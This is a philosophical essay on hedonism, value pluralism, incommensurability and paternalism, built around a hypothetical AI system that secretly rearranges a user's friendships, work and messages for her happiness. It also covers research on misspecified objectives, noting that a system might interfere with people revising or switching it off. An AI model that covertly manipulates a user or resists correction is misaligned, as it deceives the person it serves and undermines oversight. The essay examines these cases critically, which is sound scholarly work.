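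Feldman, also a hedonist, denies premise 2 in another way. He holds that pleasure in something true adds more to wellbeing than the same pleasure in something false, so the pleasures the machine provides count for less. Ana would lose little by this standard, because her friends really do like her and only her belief that she was lucky is false. But his view is no longer experience-based, since two people could feel exactly the same and one could still be better off. Sumner's requirement that happiness be authentic has the same consequence.

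### Two lives that feel the same

Lin (2016), in *How To Use the Experience Machine*, recommends that critics stop asking whether we would plug in. He asks us to compare two lives that feel exactly the same, one lived in reality and one in an experience machine. Suppose Ana and Bea have identical experiences from birth to death. Ana's friends exist, while Bea has spent her whole life in the machine, and nobody outside cares about her or depends on her. Weijers and Nicholls (2018) set out the argument in steps, which for these two come to:

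1. Ana's wellbeing is higher than Bea's.
2. If hedonism is true, Ana's wellbeing is not higher than Bea's.
3. So hedonism is false.

Neither woman faces a choice, so there is no status quo to prefer and no frightening operation to go through. Their lives are equally pleasant, so a large difference in pleasure can't hide a small difference in something else. Lin claims only that the comparison gives us some reason to reject hedonism.

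Not everyone shares the intuition. Bramble thinks that Lin's version makes the objection much weaker, because it is more natural to say that two lives that feel identical are equally good than that someone halfway through her life should plug in. Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer suspect that we prefer the real life for moral reasons, since a person can do some good in the real world.

Weijers and Nicholls raise what they call the freebie problem. Suppose you are 95 per cent sure that hedonism is true, and you must choose between a real life and an equally pleasant unreal one. You lose nothing by choosing the real life, and you gain some wellbeing if hedonism is false, so you should choose it just in case. We would therefore expect even people who are nearly certain of hedonism to prefer the real life.

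This is a good objection to Cosker-Rowland's study, which asked people what Boris should choose. It has less force against Lin's question of who is better off. Someone who is 95 per cent sure of hedonism should think it very likely that Ana and Bea are equally well off, whichever life she would choose. In the experiments by Kneer and Haybron described earlier, people judging a deceived man's life went mostly by his state of mind. So people may favour reality more when choosing than when judging how well a life has gone. But the studies used different stories and different people, and only an experiment that asked both questions about the same two lives could settle this.

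Bramble argues that nothing can benefit or harm a person without changing her experiences. If something could benefit her without changing them, he says, it could do so even after her death. But Van Gogh's enormous posthumous fame did not make his life any less unfortunate, so Bramble concludes that nothing can benefit anyone in this way. The weak point is his claim that such benefits would be possible after death. Knowing the truth and having real friends could be good for a person even if they are not experiences, and she can do both only while she is alive.

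If Lin's comparison succeeds, it shows that something besides experience counts, but not how much. Ana might be only slightly better off than Bea, and a small increase in Bea's happiness might reverse the ranking. The results for Boris suggest that many people would trade reality for greater happiness, since 90 per cent chose reality for him when he would lose no happiness, but fewer than half did when he would lose a lot.

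### The discovery pill

Yudkowsky's essay *Not For the Sake of Happiness (Alone)* starts with a conversation with the futurist Greg Stock, who told him that pills would one day simulate the joy of scientific discovery and be so much more fun that real science couldn't compete. Yudkowsky agreed that this was possible and said he would make sure never to take the pills.

He thinks full value requires both a real discovery and a person who takes joy in it. He decides, for example, that he wouldn't value a screensaver producing beautiful pictures in a closed room that nobody ever entered.

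Suppose an AI's objective scores joy and discovery separately from 0 to 10. The pill scores 10 for joy and 0 for discovery, while a year of real research scores 6 and 3. If the objective adds the scores, the pill gets 10 and the research gets 9, so the system will hand out pills. If it multiplies them, the pill gets 0 and the research gets 18. Multiplication is stricter than Yudkowsky's claim, since he says only that *full* value needs both, and the pill's joy could still be worth something. But any rule that reflects his claim has to give joy less credit when there is no discovery behind it, and addition gives it the same credit either way.

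The essay is about what Yudkowsky values when deciding "where to steer the future", not strictly about wellbeing, so Silverstein could say that a world of contented pill-takers lacks something admirable but is no worse for them. Still, Yudkowsky is unusually direct about cases like Ana's. He says it matters to him whether people reached a good outcome by their own efforts, even if they would never know that a "puppet master" had arranged it. He adds that this is an important ethical issue when some agents are powerful enough to "helpfully tweak people's futures without their knowledge".

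### If hedonism is true, and if it is false

If hedonism is true, an AI system that aims to do what is best for Ana should give weight to the truth of her beliefs only so far as it affects how she feels. If an experience machine would give her the most pleasure, it would be best for her, even though she would refuse it. A system that needed her permission would then have to leave her worse off than she could be. Justifying a decision to override her refusal would still require the premise that a large enough benefit makes doing so permissible.

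Act-utilitarians accept that premise, and a capable AI system would make the consequences of accepting it more extreme. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy says that a hedonistic utilitarian today shouldn't plug into an experience machine herself, because she could create more happiness by staying out and persuading others to go in. If an AI system could recruit people and maintain the machines, she would no longer have that reason to stay out. Bramble's version of hedonism gives the system some reason not to plug people in. If the greatest pleasures require real love, it should find people friends instead, as Ana's system did.

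If hedonism is false, the system needs information about more than how people feel. Ana and Bea would give the same answers to every survey and have the same moods at every moment, so even an accurate score of their feelings would be the same for both. The system would have to check facts about the world, such as whether Ana's friends like her and whether her work achieves anything. Its designers would also have to decide how much happiness these things are worth.

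Designers who can't decide whether hedonism is true can still learn from the freebie problem. When two plans would make Ana equally happy and one would leave her with a truer picture of her life, they lose nothing by choosing that one. Her system could have told her that she would probably get on with those two people. If she would have enjoyed their company just as much after being told, even designers who were almost certain of hedonism had no reason to hide the introduction.

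## Many values and a single objective

Suppose the designers of Ana's AI system decide that hedonism is false, so they add friendship and knowledge to its objective, alongside happiness, and give each a weight. This meets one pluralist objection to happiness-maximising systems. But philosophers use "pluralism" for at least three claims, and a longer list of goods accommodates only one of them.

### Three claims called pluralism

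**Pluralism about wellbeing** is the claim that a person's wellbeing consists of several goods that can't be reduced to one another. Isaiah Berlin argued in *Two Concepts of Liberty* (1958) that human ends are many and conflict, so people sometimes have to sacrifice one to pursue another. He was writing mainly about political ideals such as liberty and equality, but such conflicts also arise within a single life. Someone may have to choose between completely absorbing research and long evenings with friends. Pluralism is incompatible with the view that happiness is all that is good for a person, and so with that reason for building a system to maximise happiness, but it is compatible with a system that maximises a mixture of goods.

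**Pluralism about morality** is the claim that we have moral duties besides promoting wellbeing. In *The Right and the Good* (1930), W. D. Ross listed several basic duties, including keeping promises, making up for wrongs, returning favours and doing good. He compared keeping a promise that would bring one person 1,000 units of good with breaking it to bring someone else 1,001. He didn't think the extra unit justified breaking the promise, though a much larger gain might.

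Ross's claim is an objection to any system that only maximises wellbeing, even one with a perfect account of what wellbeing is. If Ana has promised to help a colleague on Saturday, then on Ross's view it would be wrong for the system to cancel just because doing so would slightly increase total wellbeing. A hedonist about wellbeing can agree with Ross about this.

John Rawls argued in *Political Liberalism* (1993) that people who reason carefully and in good faith will keep disagreeing about the good life for as long as they are free to. He called this **reasonable pluralism**. It is a problem for a system that applies one account of the good life to everybody, even a long and thoughtful one. A Carmelite nun and a bond trader, for example, might both reject the designers' weighting of values, for opposite reasons.

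Rawls's claim doesn't imply that the nun and the trader are both right. Weinstock (1998), in *Moral pluralism*, mentions the stronger possibility that a society contains radically different moralities that are all permissible. He says this might justify keeping particular conceptions of the good life out of public policy. Whether disagreement alone limits anyone's authority is a question about standing.

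### When neither option is better

When several goods count, some comparisons become very hard. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* calls two options incommensurable when neither is better and they aren't equally good. This sounds impossible because we are used to comparing things like lengths, where either one is greater or the two are equal. The philosopher Ruth Chang uses the term "Trichotomy Thesis" for the assumption that values work the same way.

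The usual argument against the thesis is the small-improvement argument. Chang gave it this name, but several philosophers had used it earlier, including Joseph Raz, who imagined someone choosing between a successful career as a lawyer and one as a clarinettist. With a £500 pay rise as the small improvement, it goes like this:

1. The legal career is neither better nor worse than the musical one.
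2. The legal career with an extra £500 a year is better than the legal career without it.
3. The legal career with the extra £500 is not better than the musical one.
4. So the two original careers are not equally good, and none of the three usual relations holds between them.

The conclusion follows because anything better than one of two equally good options must also be better than the other. If the careers had been exactly equal, an extra £500 for one would have made it the better career.

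Many philosophers conclude that such options can't be compared. Chang (2002), in *The Possibility of Parity*, argues that besides being better, worse or equal, they can be comparable in a fourth way, which she calls being "on a par". Her example is the creativity of Mozart and Michelangelo. She imagines a line of sculptors, each slightly less creative than the one before, from Michelangelo down to someone hopeless. Mozart is clearly more creative than the last sculptor, so those two are comparable. Chang thinks that one small step along the line can't turn a comparable pair into an incomparable one. If so, Mozart must be comparable with everyone in the line, including Michelangelo.

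A single score can't represent this. Suppose a wellbeing function gives the musical career 70. The legal career is neither better nor worse, so it must also get 70. The pay rise improves the legal career, so with the rise it must get more than 70, say 70.1. It then scores higher than the musical career, which contradicts step 3. Choosing other numbers doesn't help, because if neither of two numbers is larger, they must be equal.

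A range of scores has problems too. Suppose the legal career gets 60 to 80, and one option counts as better than another only if its whole range is above the other's. With the pay rise, the career might get 60.1 to 80.1, which overlaps with the old range, so the rise doesn't count as an improvement. There are cleverer ways to compare ranges, but Chang argues in *Parity, interval value, and choice* that no interval representation of value is compatible with parity.

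The designers could instead keep several scoring rules and count one option as better only when all the rules agree. Some rules would favour law and others music, but every rule would favour law with the pay rise over law without it. This approach is consistent with every step of the argument. However, the system would then have a set of acceptable careers and no instruction for choosing among them, so it would no longer be maximising a single score.

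Not everyone accepts that parity exists. One of the careers may be better, though we can't tell which. Or "better than" may be vague, like "bald", and the two careers may be a borderline case. Chang grants that the small-improvement argument alone is consistent with vagueness, and she argues against that explanation separately. The philosopher John Broome has argued that vagueness rules out incommensurability, but critics have found many counterexamples to a principle his argument relies on.

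These explanations matter to a designer because they have different implications for what a better system could achieve. If we are merely ignorant, there is a correct score and a well-informed system might find it. If "better than" is vague, any exact score is arbitrary, because the facts don't settle the comparison. If the careers are on a par, no pair of scores is correct, however much the system learns about Ana.

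A system that uses exact scores anyway will let trivial things decide important matters. If law and music both score 70, it will steer Ana into law for an extra £500 a year. Wlodek Rabinowicz's analysis of parity offers better guidance. On his account, two things are on a par when it is permissible to prefer either, so Ana could choose music without making a mistake for the system to correct.

### Trade-offs and weighted indexes

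Monists, who think there is only one basic value, can reply that people trade off goods all the time. Ana leaves a dinner early to finish some work. She turns down a better-paid job to stay near her sister. If she can weigh friendship against achievement, the monist says, both must contain some amount of the same thing. Monism also has the advantage of simplicity. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Value Pluralism* acknowledges that pluralists struggle to explain how different basic values can be compared.

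Trade-offs don't prove monism, though. Ana's leaving the dinner shows that she preferred to leave, which would be reasonable even if the two evenings were on a par. When one option is clearly better, the comparison may depend on a standard such as how well her life goes overall. Friendship and achievement both contribute to that, but it need not be a separate good, like pleasure, that both of them produce. Still, the monist is right that a pluralist who called every trade-off impossible would be badly wrong about ordinary life.

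This helps a more moderate opponent, who accepts that there are many goods and proposes to maximise a weighted index of them. Suppose Ana has ten free hours a week, and the system can plan each hour for happiness, friendship or knowledge, with weights of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3. If the index is the sum of hours multiplied by their weights, all ten hours should go to happiness, because each hour adds the most there.

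That is an objection to this particular index. Most goods have diminishing returns, so suppose the index uses the square root of the hours instead:

index = 0.5√h + 0.4√f + 0.3√k, where h + f + k = 10

The best plan is now 5 hours for happiness, 3.2 for friendship and 1.8 for knowledge. A pluralist about wellbeing can therefore have a maximising system that pursues every good, provided the goods are commensurable enough for the index to make sense.

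The index answers the other claims much less well. Ross would object that Ana's promise to her colleague binds her even if keeping it isn't the best use of her Saturday. The nun and the trader would ask where 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3 came from. The designers could learn separate weights for each person, but if two plans are on a par for Ana, even a perfect study of her wouldn't yield exact weights.

### Autonomy as a filter on the other goods

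*AI Safety, Ethics, and Society* doubts that a list of goods is still plural if autonomy and happiness filter everything else on it. Suppose the filter is strict, so that friendship and knowledge add to Ana's wellbeing only if she has them through her own choices. She could freely choose a life with 8 points of friendship and 2 of knowledge, for a total of 10, or one with 5 of friendship and 7 of knowledge, for a total of 12. Both lives pass the filter and are equally autonomous, so the difference comes from friendship and knowledge, which are still separate goods. A completely autonomous life without either would score zero.

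Adding happiness as a second filter doesn't change this. Friendship would then count only if Ana chose it and enjoys it, but two lives that pass both filters could still contain different amounts of friendship. The list is still plural but less objective, since nothing on it is good for Ana unless she chooses and enjoys it. This brings the view close to Parfit's mixed theory.

The list would shrink to one good, autonomy, only if friendship and knowledge were valuable merely as ways of exercising it. In that case, someone who freely spent her life counting blades of grass would be doing as well as someone who just as freely spent it serving her community. The textbook uses almost exactly this comparison to show why people find objective lists attractive, so a list theorist has no reason to reduce the list to autonomy.

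More seriously, a strict filter excludes too much. Ana's parents sent her to school without asking whether she wanted to learn to read, and reading has surely been good for her. It is also unclear which choices the filter should apply to. The system secretly arranged for her to meet her two new friends, but she decided to keep seeing them. The friendships count as good for her if that decision is enough, but if the meeting itself had to be her choice, the filter oddly implies that a year of real friendship has done nothing for her. Autonomy is more plausibly one important good among others, or a constraint on what people may do to Ana, which need not affect how good the results are for her.

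### Goods that the objective leaves out

Even designers who believe in a weighted index will probably forget something, or leave it out because they can't measure it. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, studied what happens then. Their mathematical model has four main assumptions:

- A person cares about L attributes of the world, and her utility rises with each of them.
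- Resources are limited, so beyond some point she can have more of one attribute only by having less of another. Each attribute also has a lowest possible value.
- The system's objective includes only J of the attributes, where J is smaller than L, and rises with each of those.
- The system keeps changing the world until its objective is as high as possible, or goes on raising it without limit.

From these they prove that if the world settles into a final state, every omitted attribute ends up at its lowest possible value. This is because if any friendship were left, the system could give up a little of it and use the freed resources to produce more happiness, so the state would not be final.

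Their main theorem assumes that pushing the world too far in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable. (Formally, for every utility level u, the set of feasible states with utility of at least u is compact.) It also assumes that an omitted attribute can fall low enough. Optimisation then eventually takes the person's utility below any given level, whichever attributes the designers include, as long as they leave at least one out. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove the converse, that without the compactness condition there is no such guarantee.

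Their own example is a system that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, diversity and the community's wellbeing, but the objective includes only two of these. True utility is the sum of all four, and the sum of their squares can't exceed 100. As the system optimises this objective, true utility rises, levels off and then falls.

The same arithmetic works for Ana. Suppose her wellbeing is happiness plus friendship plus knowledge, their squares can add up to at most 100, and none can go below zero. The system maximises happiness alone, and takes what it needs equally from friendship and knowledge:

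| Happiness | Friendship | Knowledge | Wellbeing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6.9 | 6.9 | 15.9 |
| 6 | 5.7 | 5.7 | 17.3 |
| 9 | 3.1 | 3.1 | 15.2 |
| 10 | 0 | 0 | 10.0 |

Ana is better off in the second row than in the first, and someone who checked on her at that point would be pleased with the system, but the damage comes later. In this example friendship cannot fall below zero, so her wellbeing never falls below 10. The unlimited losses in the theorem would occur only if friendship could keep falling, through estrangement into ever worse enmity, while each extra point of happiness mattered less and less.

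Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also discuss remedies. One is to forbid the system to change anything its objective doesn't mention. This would prevent the harm in Ana's case, but because she starts with all her resources in use, it would also prevent any gain. Another is for people to keep revising the objective as the situation changes, and to switch the system off if necessary. Stopping when happiness reaches 6 would leave Ana close to the best possible result, which is about 5.8 of each good. In the model, properly combining the two remedies leads to the best state, though Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell concede that each is hard to implement. People must also remain able to change the objective, and a system might interfere with that.

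The theorem does not count against hedonism, because one of its assumptions is that the omitted attributes matter. If happiness were the only thing good for Ana, an objective containing only happiness would leave nothing out, and the last row of the table would be the best.

It is also not an argument for parity. In the model, the person has a complete utility function that ranks every possible state, and the trouble arises only because the designers failed to copy all of it. Someone who believes in parity thinks no such function exists. As stated, the two objections can't both apply to the same case, but a designer has to worry about both until she knows which is right.

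The model also assumes that the system can reduce friendship without reducing happiness, which is mostly false at present. Ana's system found her friends because friends make people happy, so it increased a good that its objective didn't include. The theorem becomes more relevant as a system finds ways to produce happiness that don't involve friends, such as the implants discussed earlier. The theorem is about where optimisation ends up, so it can't be used to predict how soon a real system, with limited power and people watching it, would start doing harm.

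### Tasioulas against optimising

Both the weighted index and the remedies in the model are attempts to optimise better. Tasioulas (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence, Humanistic Ethics*, thinks optimising is the wrong approach to much of ethics. He mainly criticises the computer scientist Stuart Russell, whose book *Human Compatible* he reads as assuming that the right act is whatever best fulfils human preferences overall, which makes ethics a matter of predicting and optimising. Tasioulas suspects that this is close to the default view among leading people in AI.

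Some of his objections are familiar from debates about utilitarianism. If enough Romans want to watch lions eat a few Christians, adding up preferences could justify it. Preferences can also be prejudiced, misinformed or the product of oppression. The lion example applies equally to a system that maximises total happiness, but the objection about misinformed preferences is weaker against such a system, because a hedonist doesn't claim that satisfying a preference is good in itself.

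Tasioulas's positive view covers plural values, procedures and participation. On values, he thinks several options are often eligible and none is best. Teaching may be a better career for someone than surgery, even if no single career is best for her. He uses this to question a popular argument for algorithms, that they remove "noise", meaning unwanted variation between, say, two judges deciding similar cases. If the relevant values don't determine a single answer, some of that variation may be acceptable. He adds that people express and develop their characters by choosing between eligible options, which is a reason to leave such choices to them.

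Tasioulas's argument counts against having an AI system make the final choice, but not against having it help. He accepts that some options are worse than others, so the system could still rule out the bad ones. It could tell Ana that a third career would be worse for her than either law or music, and leave her to choose between those two.

He compares the procedures for diagnosing cancer and sentencing criminals. Patients mostly want the diagnosis to be accurate and don't much care whether a doctor or a machine makes it. But he thinks we would lose something if a machine sentenced people, even if its sentences were less biased, because it can't answer for its decision as a fellow citizen can. The comparison shows that the value of a procedure depends on the decision. Some of what Ana's system does, such as finding a free slot for the dentist, is like the diagnosis, but letting one of her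 friendships fade is much less like it.

Tasioulas holds that wellbeing consists mainly in successfully engaging in valuable pursuits, so a government couldn't give people good lives by putting a happiness drug in the water. This is a strong objection to the drug but a weaker one to Ana's system, because she participates actively in her new friendships and in her work, even though she had no part in how they came about. A defender of the system could say that luck plays the same role in most people's lives.

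Tasioulas also replies briefly to Rawls that how we should respond to reasonable disagreement is itself an ethical question, so we can't avoid taking a position on what is true by pointing out the disagreement. This seems right, since designers who give each user whatever life that user believes in still have to defend that policy on ethical grounds. But the policy is different from imposing the designers' own view, and the nun and the trader may both have reason to prefer it.

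### Living with people who want other things

The theorem about omitted goods also raises a worry about people. If a slightly wrong objective is disastrous under extreme optimisation, then other people's values may be disastrous by our standards, since nobody's values are exactly like ours. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith explores this worry in *An Even Deeper Atheism* (2024), where he imagines classical utilitarians who disagree slightly about which pleasure is best and asks whether each would regard the others' ideal universe as almost worthless. Taken to its extreme, the reasoning implies that each person should trust nobody but herself with power, and perhaps not even the person she will be next year. Carlsmith doesn't endorse this conclusion and thinks several of the assumptions behind it are questionable.

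The title of Carlsmith's next essay, *Being Nicer than Clippy* (2024), uses a nickname for the paperclip maximiser, an imaginary AI that turns everything, including people, into paperclips. Carlsmith points out that a utilitarian with enough power would have a similar reason to replace people, because human bodies are an inefficient way to produce pleasure.

Carlsmith then imagines a sect of kind, law-abiding people who love paperclips and spend their own money filling their own garages with them. Most of us would find this strange but none of our business. The same goes for Jim, who sits drinking in front of bad television when he would enjoy Mozart more. Carlsmith calls a preference about what Jim does in his own space "meddling". Liberal societies let people with different values live together partly by setting boundaries around such spaces, and theories that rank whole worlds by how good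 they are tend to leave those boundaries out.

A happiness-maximising system has meddling preferences by design. It would treat Jim's evening as a missed opportunity even if it knew that he was happy enough and wanted to be left alone. Adding friendship and knowledge to the objective makes this worse in one respect, because his evening could then fall short in more ways.

Carlsmith thinks there are limits to what people may do inside their own boundaries. For example, nobody may torture a child in their own living room, and we may cross the boundary to stop it. He also thinks that values can matter a great deal without justifying force. If the sect peacefully came to own most of the universe and filled it with paperclips, he would call that a catastrophic waste, but very different from an invasion. He suggests extending similar tolerance to AI systems with unusual values, if they matter morally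 and respect other people's boundaries.

A utilitarian can reply that we respect boundaries only because meddlers usually make things worse, so a system that reliably made things better would be an exception. Carlsmith agrees that tolerance has practical benefits, but he thinks decent people also give what others want some weight for its own sake. His case rests mostly on our reactions to examples like the sect, so it won't persuade a utilitarian who distrusts those reactions. He also admits that it is hard to say where one person's space ends. Ana's draining friend, for example, has a stake in their friendship too.

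### Language models and disagreement

AI researchers have begun to treat disagreement between people as a technical problem, under the name "pluralistic alignment". *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen et al., 2024) distinguishes three things a language model might do. It could present the whole range of reasonable answers to a question, adopt a particular perspective on request, or give different answers as often as the people in some population would. The paper's early experiments suggested that the usual training for helpfulness and safety can make a model's answers less representative in this last sense.

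Later work has found the same lack of variety on a larger scale. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang et al., 2025) surveyed about 15,000 people in five countries and found that their preferences varied much more than the answers of 21 leading language models. *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs* (Poole-Dayan et al., 2025) asked Americans whether models' answers represented their views, and found that all eight models fell well short of covering the range of views.

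This research is mostly about reasonable pluralism, and its methods are better suited to a model that answers questions than to a system that acts. If Ana asks whether to take a demanding job, a chatbot can set out what a hedonist, an ambitious colleague and a devoted parent would each say, but her system can arrange her week in only one way. Matching the distribution of values in a population would be absurd here, because the fact that 60 per cent of people would put happiness first is no reason to give Ana a 60 per cent chance of having her life planned around happiness.

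Adopting a perspective on request is more promising, since the system could plan her week by her own values. The nun and the trader could then use the same system without either accepting the other's weights. But each of them would have to know the system is there and tell it what they care about, and Ana has never had the chance to do that.

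## Autonomy and the objection to paternalism

Suppose Ana's AI system planned her week according to her own values, which it had inferred from a year of her messages. Many people would still object that the week was hers to plan. They usually appeal to autonomy, but philosophers disagree about what autonomy requires, and the main accounts imply different conclusions about Ana's case.

### Four accounts of autonomy

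In 1971 Harry Frankfurt distinguished wanting something from wanting to be moved by that desire. One of his examples is a drug addict who craves the drug but doesn't want to act on the craving. Frankfurt was writing about free will and what makes someone a person, but other philosophers used his idea to build an account of autonomy. On this account, people govern themselves when they act on desires they approve of having. Ana meets this standard because she wants to see her new friends and is glad that she does. A person with the implant that makes its owner glad to have it would also meet it, because the standard doesn't depend on where the approval came from.

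Gerald Dworkin started from a similar idea and added a requirement of "procedural independence". A person's approval of her desires counts only if nobody has produced it by means such as manipulation, deception or withholding relevant facts. In *The Theory and Practice of Autonomy* (1988) he described autonomy as the capacity to reflect critically on one's desires and to accept them or try to change them. Ana still has that capacity, but she can't reflect on an influence she has never heard of. She may have asked herself why she drifted away from her old friend and decided she had outgrown the friendship, when the real reason was that she kept seeing the messages too late.

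John Christman argued in a 1991 paper that whether a desire is autonomous depends on how the person came to have it. Roughly, the desire is autonomous if she did not resist the process that gave it to her, or would not have resisted if she had paid attention to it, provided that she can think clearly about it and isn't deceiving herself. Applying this to Ana would mean showing her a log of what the system did. If she didn't mind the arranged meetings but was furious about the message queue, as she might be, then her fondness for her new friends would be autonomous but her indifference to the old one would not.

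Joseph Raz, in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), thought an autonomous person needs the right mental abilities, an adequate range of options, and independence from coercion and manipulation. He imagined a man trapped in a pit with enough food, who has no autonomous life because he can choose only such things as whether to eat now or later. Ana has far more options than he does, and the system may even have widened them, but it has manipulated her, so she lacks the independence Raz requires.

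What happened to Ana is clearly acceptable only on the account drawn from Frankfurt. On the other accounts, the problem is mostly the secrecy, which the company could have ended at any time.

### What counts as paternalism

In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism*, Dworkin proposes three conditions. One party acts paternalistically towards another by doing something, or omitting to do it, if:

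1. this interferes with the other person's liberty or autonomy,
2. it happens without that person's consent, and
3. the only reason for it is a belief that it will improve her welfare or otherwise promote her good.

The company behind Ana's system meets the second condition, which covers people who don't know that anything is happening. It meets the third because nobody profits. The first is harder to apply. Ana could have phoned her old friend on any day of the year, so the system barely restricted her liberty. But Dworkin holds that withholding information a person has a right to also meets this condition, and Ana plausibly has a right to know that something is sorting her messages in order to change her friendships. He admits that if we have to settle questions about rights first, "paternalism" is not a purely descriptive term.

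The system also interfered with the old friend, since it delayed his messages for Ana's good, not his. Dworkin calls paternalism "impure" when it interferes with more people than it protects. His example is a ban on making cigarettes, which restricts manufacturers to protect smokers.

People who accept some paternalism disagree about how much. In *On Liberty* (1859), Mill imagined someone about to cross an unsafe bridge when there is no time to warn him. He thought anyone could seize the man and turn him back without really infringing his liberty, because liberty means doing what one wants and the man does not want to fall in the water. But if the bridge is merely risky, Mill would let us only warn him, unless he is a child, delirious or too absorbed to think.

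**Soft paternalists** would allow interference only to find out whether the man is acting voluntarily and knows about the bridge. If he knows and still wants to cross, they would let him. **Hard paternalists** think it is sometimes right to stop him anyway.

Paternalists also disagree about whether to correct only the means people choose or their ends as well. Some would correct only means. They would force a seatbelt on a driver who cares more about safety than convenience, because leaving it off defeats her own purpose. Others would also force a helmet on a motorcyclist who sincerely prefers the wind in his hair, on the grounds that he is wrong to prefer it. This disagreement is separate from the one between hard and soft paternalists, though the two are easily confused. A hard paternalist may care only about means. He might, for example, take cigarettes away from a smoker who knows the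 risks, wants above all to live to ninety and keeps smoking.

Ana's system did some of each. If she had failed to notice that her manager was wearing her down, moving her to another project corrected her means. But if she kept up the draining friendship out of loyalty, knowing what it did to her mood, she had made no mistake about the facts, and the system put happiness in the place of loyalty by letting the friendship fade.

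Ben-Moshe, in *Internal and External Paternalism*, draws a slightly different distinction, asking whether the person's judgement is mistaken by a standard within her own outlook or by one wholly outside it. The internal standard includes her "true" or "ideal" self. This standard helps when someone has misunderstood her own ends, as Ana might if she thought loyalty required answering every message within the hour. But it also lets a system's designers excuse nearly any change they favour by describing it as what the ideal Ana would want.

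### A part of wellbeing or a limit on promoting it

Someone who thinks autonomy matters may mean that it is one of the things that make Ana's life go well. Or she may mean that it limits what others may do to make Ana's life go well. Suppose we could score Ana's coming year under three policies, with one number for autonomy and another for everything else that is good for her:

| | Other goods | Autonomy | Total wellbeing |
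|---|---|---|---|
| Leave her alone | 50 | 20 | 70 |
| Tell her what the system has noticed and wait for her answer | 58 | 20 | 78 |
| Arrange her week in secret | 75 | 8 | 83 |

If autonomy is only a part of wellbeing, the system should arrange her week in secret, because the extra 17 points of other goods outweigh the 12 points of autonomy she loses. If autonomy is a limit on what the system may do, it should reject the secret plan whatever the score and tell her. The two views disagree whenever secrecy adds more than 12 points of other goods. If the secret plan produced only 65 points of other goods, its total would be 73, lower than the open plan's, and both views would favour telling her.

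Giving autonomy more weight only raises that threshold. If autonomy counts double, openness scores 98 and secrecy 91, but secrecy scores higher again once it produces more than 82 points of other goods. A human meddler effectively cannot reach the threshold, because nobody can improve a friend's life that much in secret. But a system that keeps getting better at producing happiness could eventually pass any threshold its designers set.

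The views also differ when autonomy is the only thing at stake. Suppose Ana is about to join a controlling religious group, which would reduce her autonomy from 20 to 5. The system could secretly make her miss the meeting, which would reduce it only to 16. Someone who wants Ana to have as much autonomy as possible should approve, while someone who regards autonomy as a limit on what the system may do would have it warn her and leave the decision to her.

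Arneson (1998), in *Paternalism*, distinguishes two liberal arguments that correspond roughly to these views. One is that permitting paternalism does more harm than good in the long run, and the other is that paternalism violates a right of autonomy even when its consequences are good. Better technology could undermine the argument about harm, but it does not affect the argument about rights.

A limit doesn't have to be absolute. Many people who believe in one would let the system deceive Ana to save her life, much as Ross would break a promise for a large enough gain. Their view gets closer to the weighing view as they allow more exceptions, but it still forbids secretly rearranging the life of someone who is doing reasonably well.

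### Mill's arguments

In the introduction to *On Liberty*, Mill wrote that a person's own good, "either physical or moral, is not a sufficient warrant" for exercising power over him against his will. He was writing about compulsion by law or public opinion. Ana's system uses neither, so its defenders could say that it complies with the wording of Mill's principle. Whether it also complies with the principle's purpose depends on Mill's reasons for holding it.

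Mill's best-known reason is that people know their own good best. He wrote that an ordinary person has "means of knowledge immeasurably surpassing those that can be possessed by anyone else". Outsiders have to rely on general presumptions, which may be wrong or may not fit the case. This argument was strong against Victorian legislators, but it is weaker against a system that has read everything Ana has written for a year and predicts her moods better than she does.

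It doesn't disappear, however. Mill also thought that a person's voluntary choice is evidence that what he chose is desirable to him, or at least endurable. Ana's system destroys some of this evidence. Once it has pushed the friend's messages down the queue, it can't observe whether Ana would have kept answering them, so it has only its own forecast.

Mill said of the risky bridge that only the man himself can judge whether his motive for crossing justifies the danger. Suppose Ana is choosing between two jobs, one of them at a new company that has a 40 per cent chance of failing within a year. The system may estimate that chance more accurately than she does, but she also has to decide whether the work is worth the risk. A good enough system could learn her attitude to such risks if it is already settled, but if the jobs are on a par and she settles her attitude only by deciding, there is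 not yet an attitude for the system to learn.

Mill's other main reason applies even if someone else knows best. In his chapter on individuality, he argued that people exercise perception, judgement and even moral preference only in making choices, and that these abilities, like muscles, improve only with use. He granted that someone "might be guided in some good path, and kept out of harm's way" without using them, but asked what such a person's comparative worth as a human being would be. He imagined machines in human form that built houses, fought battles and said prayers, and thought it would be a considerable loss to exchange even the people of his own day for them.

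This counts against Ana's system even if all its predictions are right, because during the year she got no practice in noticing that a manager was bad for her or in ending a friendship decently. But the objection is limited, because Mill also thought it absurd for people to live as if nobody had learned anything before them. A system that told Ana what usually happens to people in her position would give her more information to judge with. She also used her own judgement when she decided to keep seeing the two people she met.

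Some evidence suggests that AI assistance can weaken abilities. The Cosmos Institute's *Brave New Nudge*, an essay by Brendan McCord, cites an experiment by Bastani and colleagues (2025) in which high-school students who used ChatGPT scored 48 per cent higher on practice assignments but 17 per cent lower on later exams taken without it. A version designed to give hints instead of answers largely avoided this loss, so the harm seems to depend on design. Schoolwork is also very different from personal decisions such as choosing friends, and nobody has yet shown that people who take advice on their lives from an AI system become worse at running them.

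The individuality argument has a more basic limitation as a defence of Mill's principle. His chapter title calls individuality "one of the elements of well-being", and if it is one element among several, enough of the others could outweigh it. Mill wanted to defend a limit on what may be done to promote a person's wellbeing, but this argument only makes autonomy part of that wellbeing. According to an introductory note to Dworkin's *Paternalism*, an earlier essay on Mill, Dworkin found two arguments in Mill, a utilitarian one that can establish only a presumption against interference and another that relies on the absolute value of free choice.

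A utilitarian can get closer to an absolute rule against paternalism by arguing that we should forbid it entirely because we can't tell the few good cases from the many bad ones. But this argument would fail if a system could reliably identify the good cases.

Even the argument from the value of free choice has exceptions. Mill wouldn't let a person sell himself into slavery, because the sale would end the freedom that justifies respecting his choices. The same reasoning could justify a system in keeping Ana out of the controlling group, but not in choosing her lunches.

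### Insult and respect

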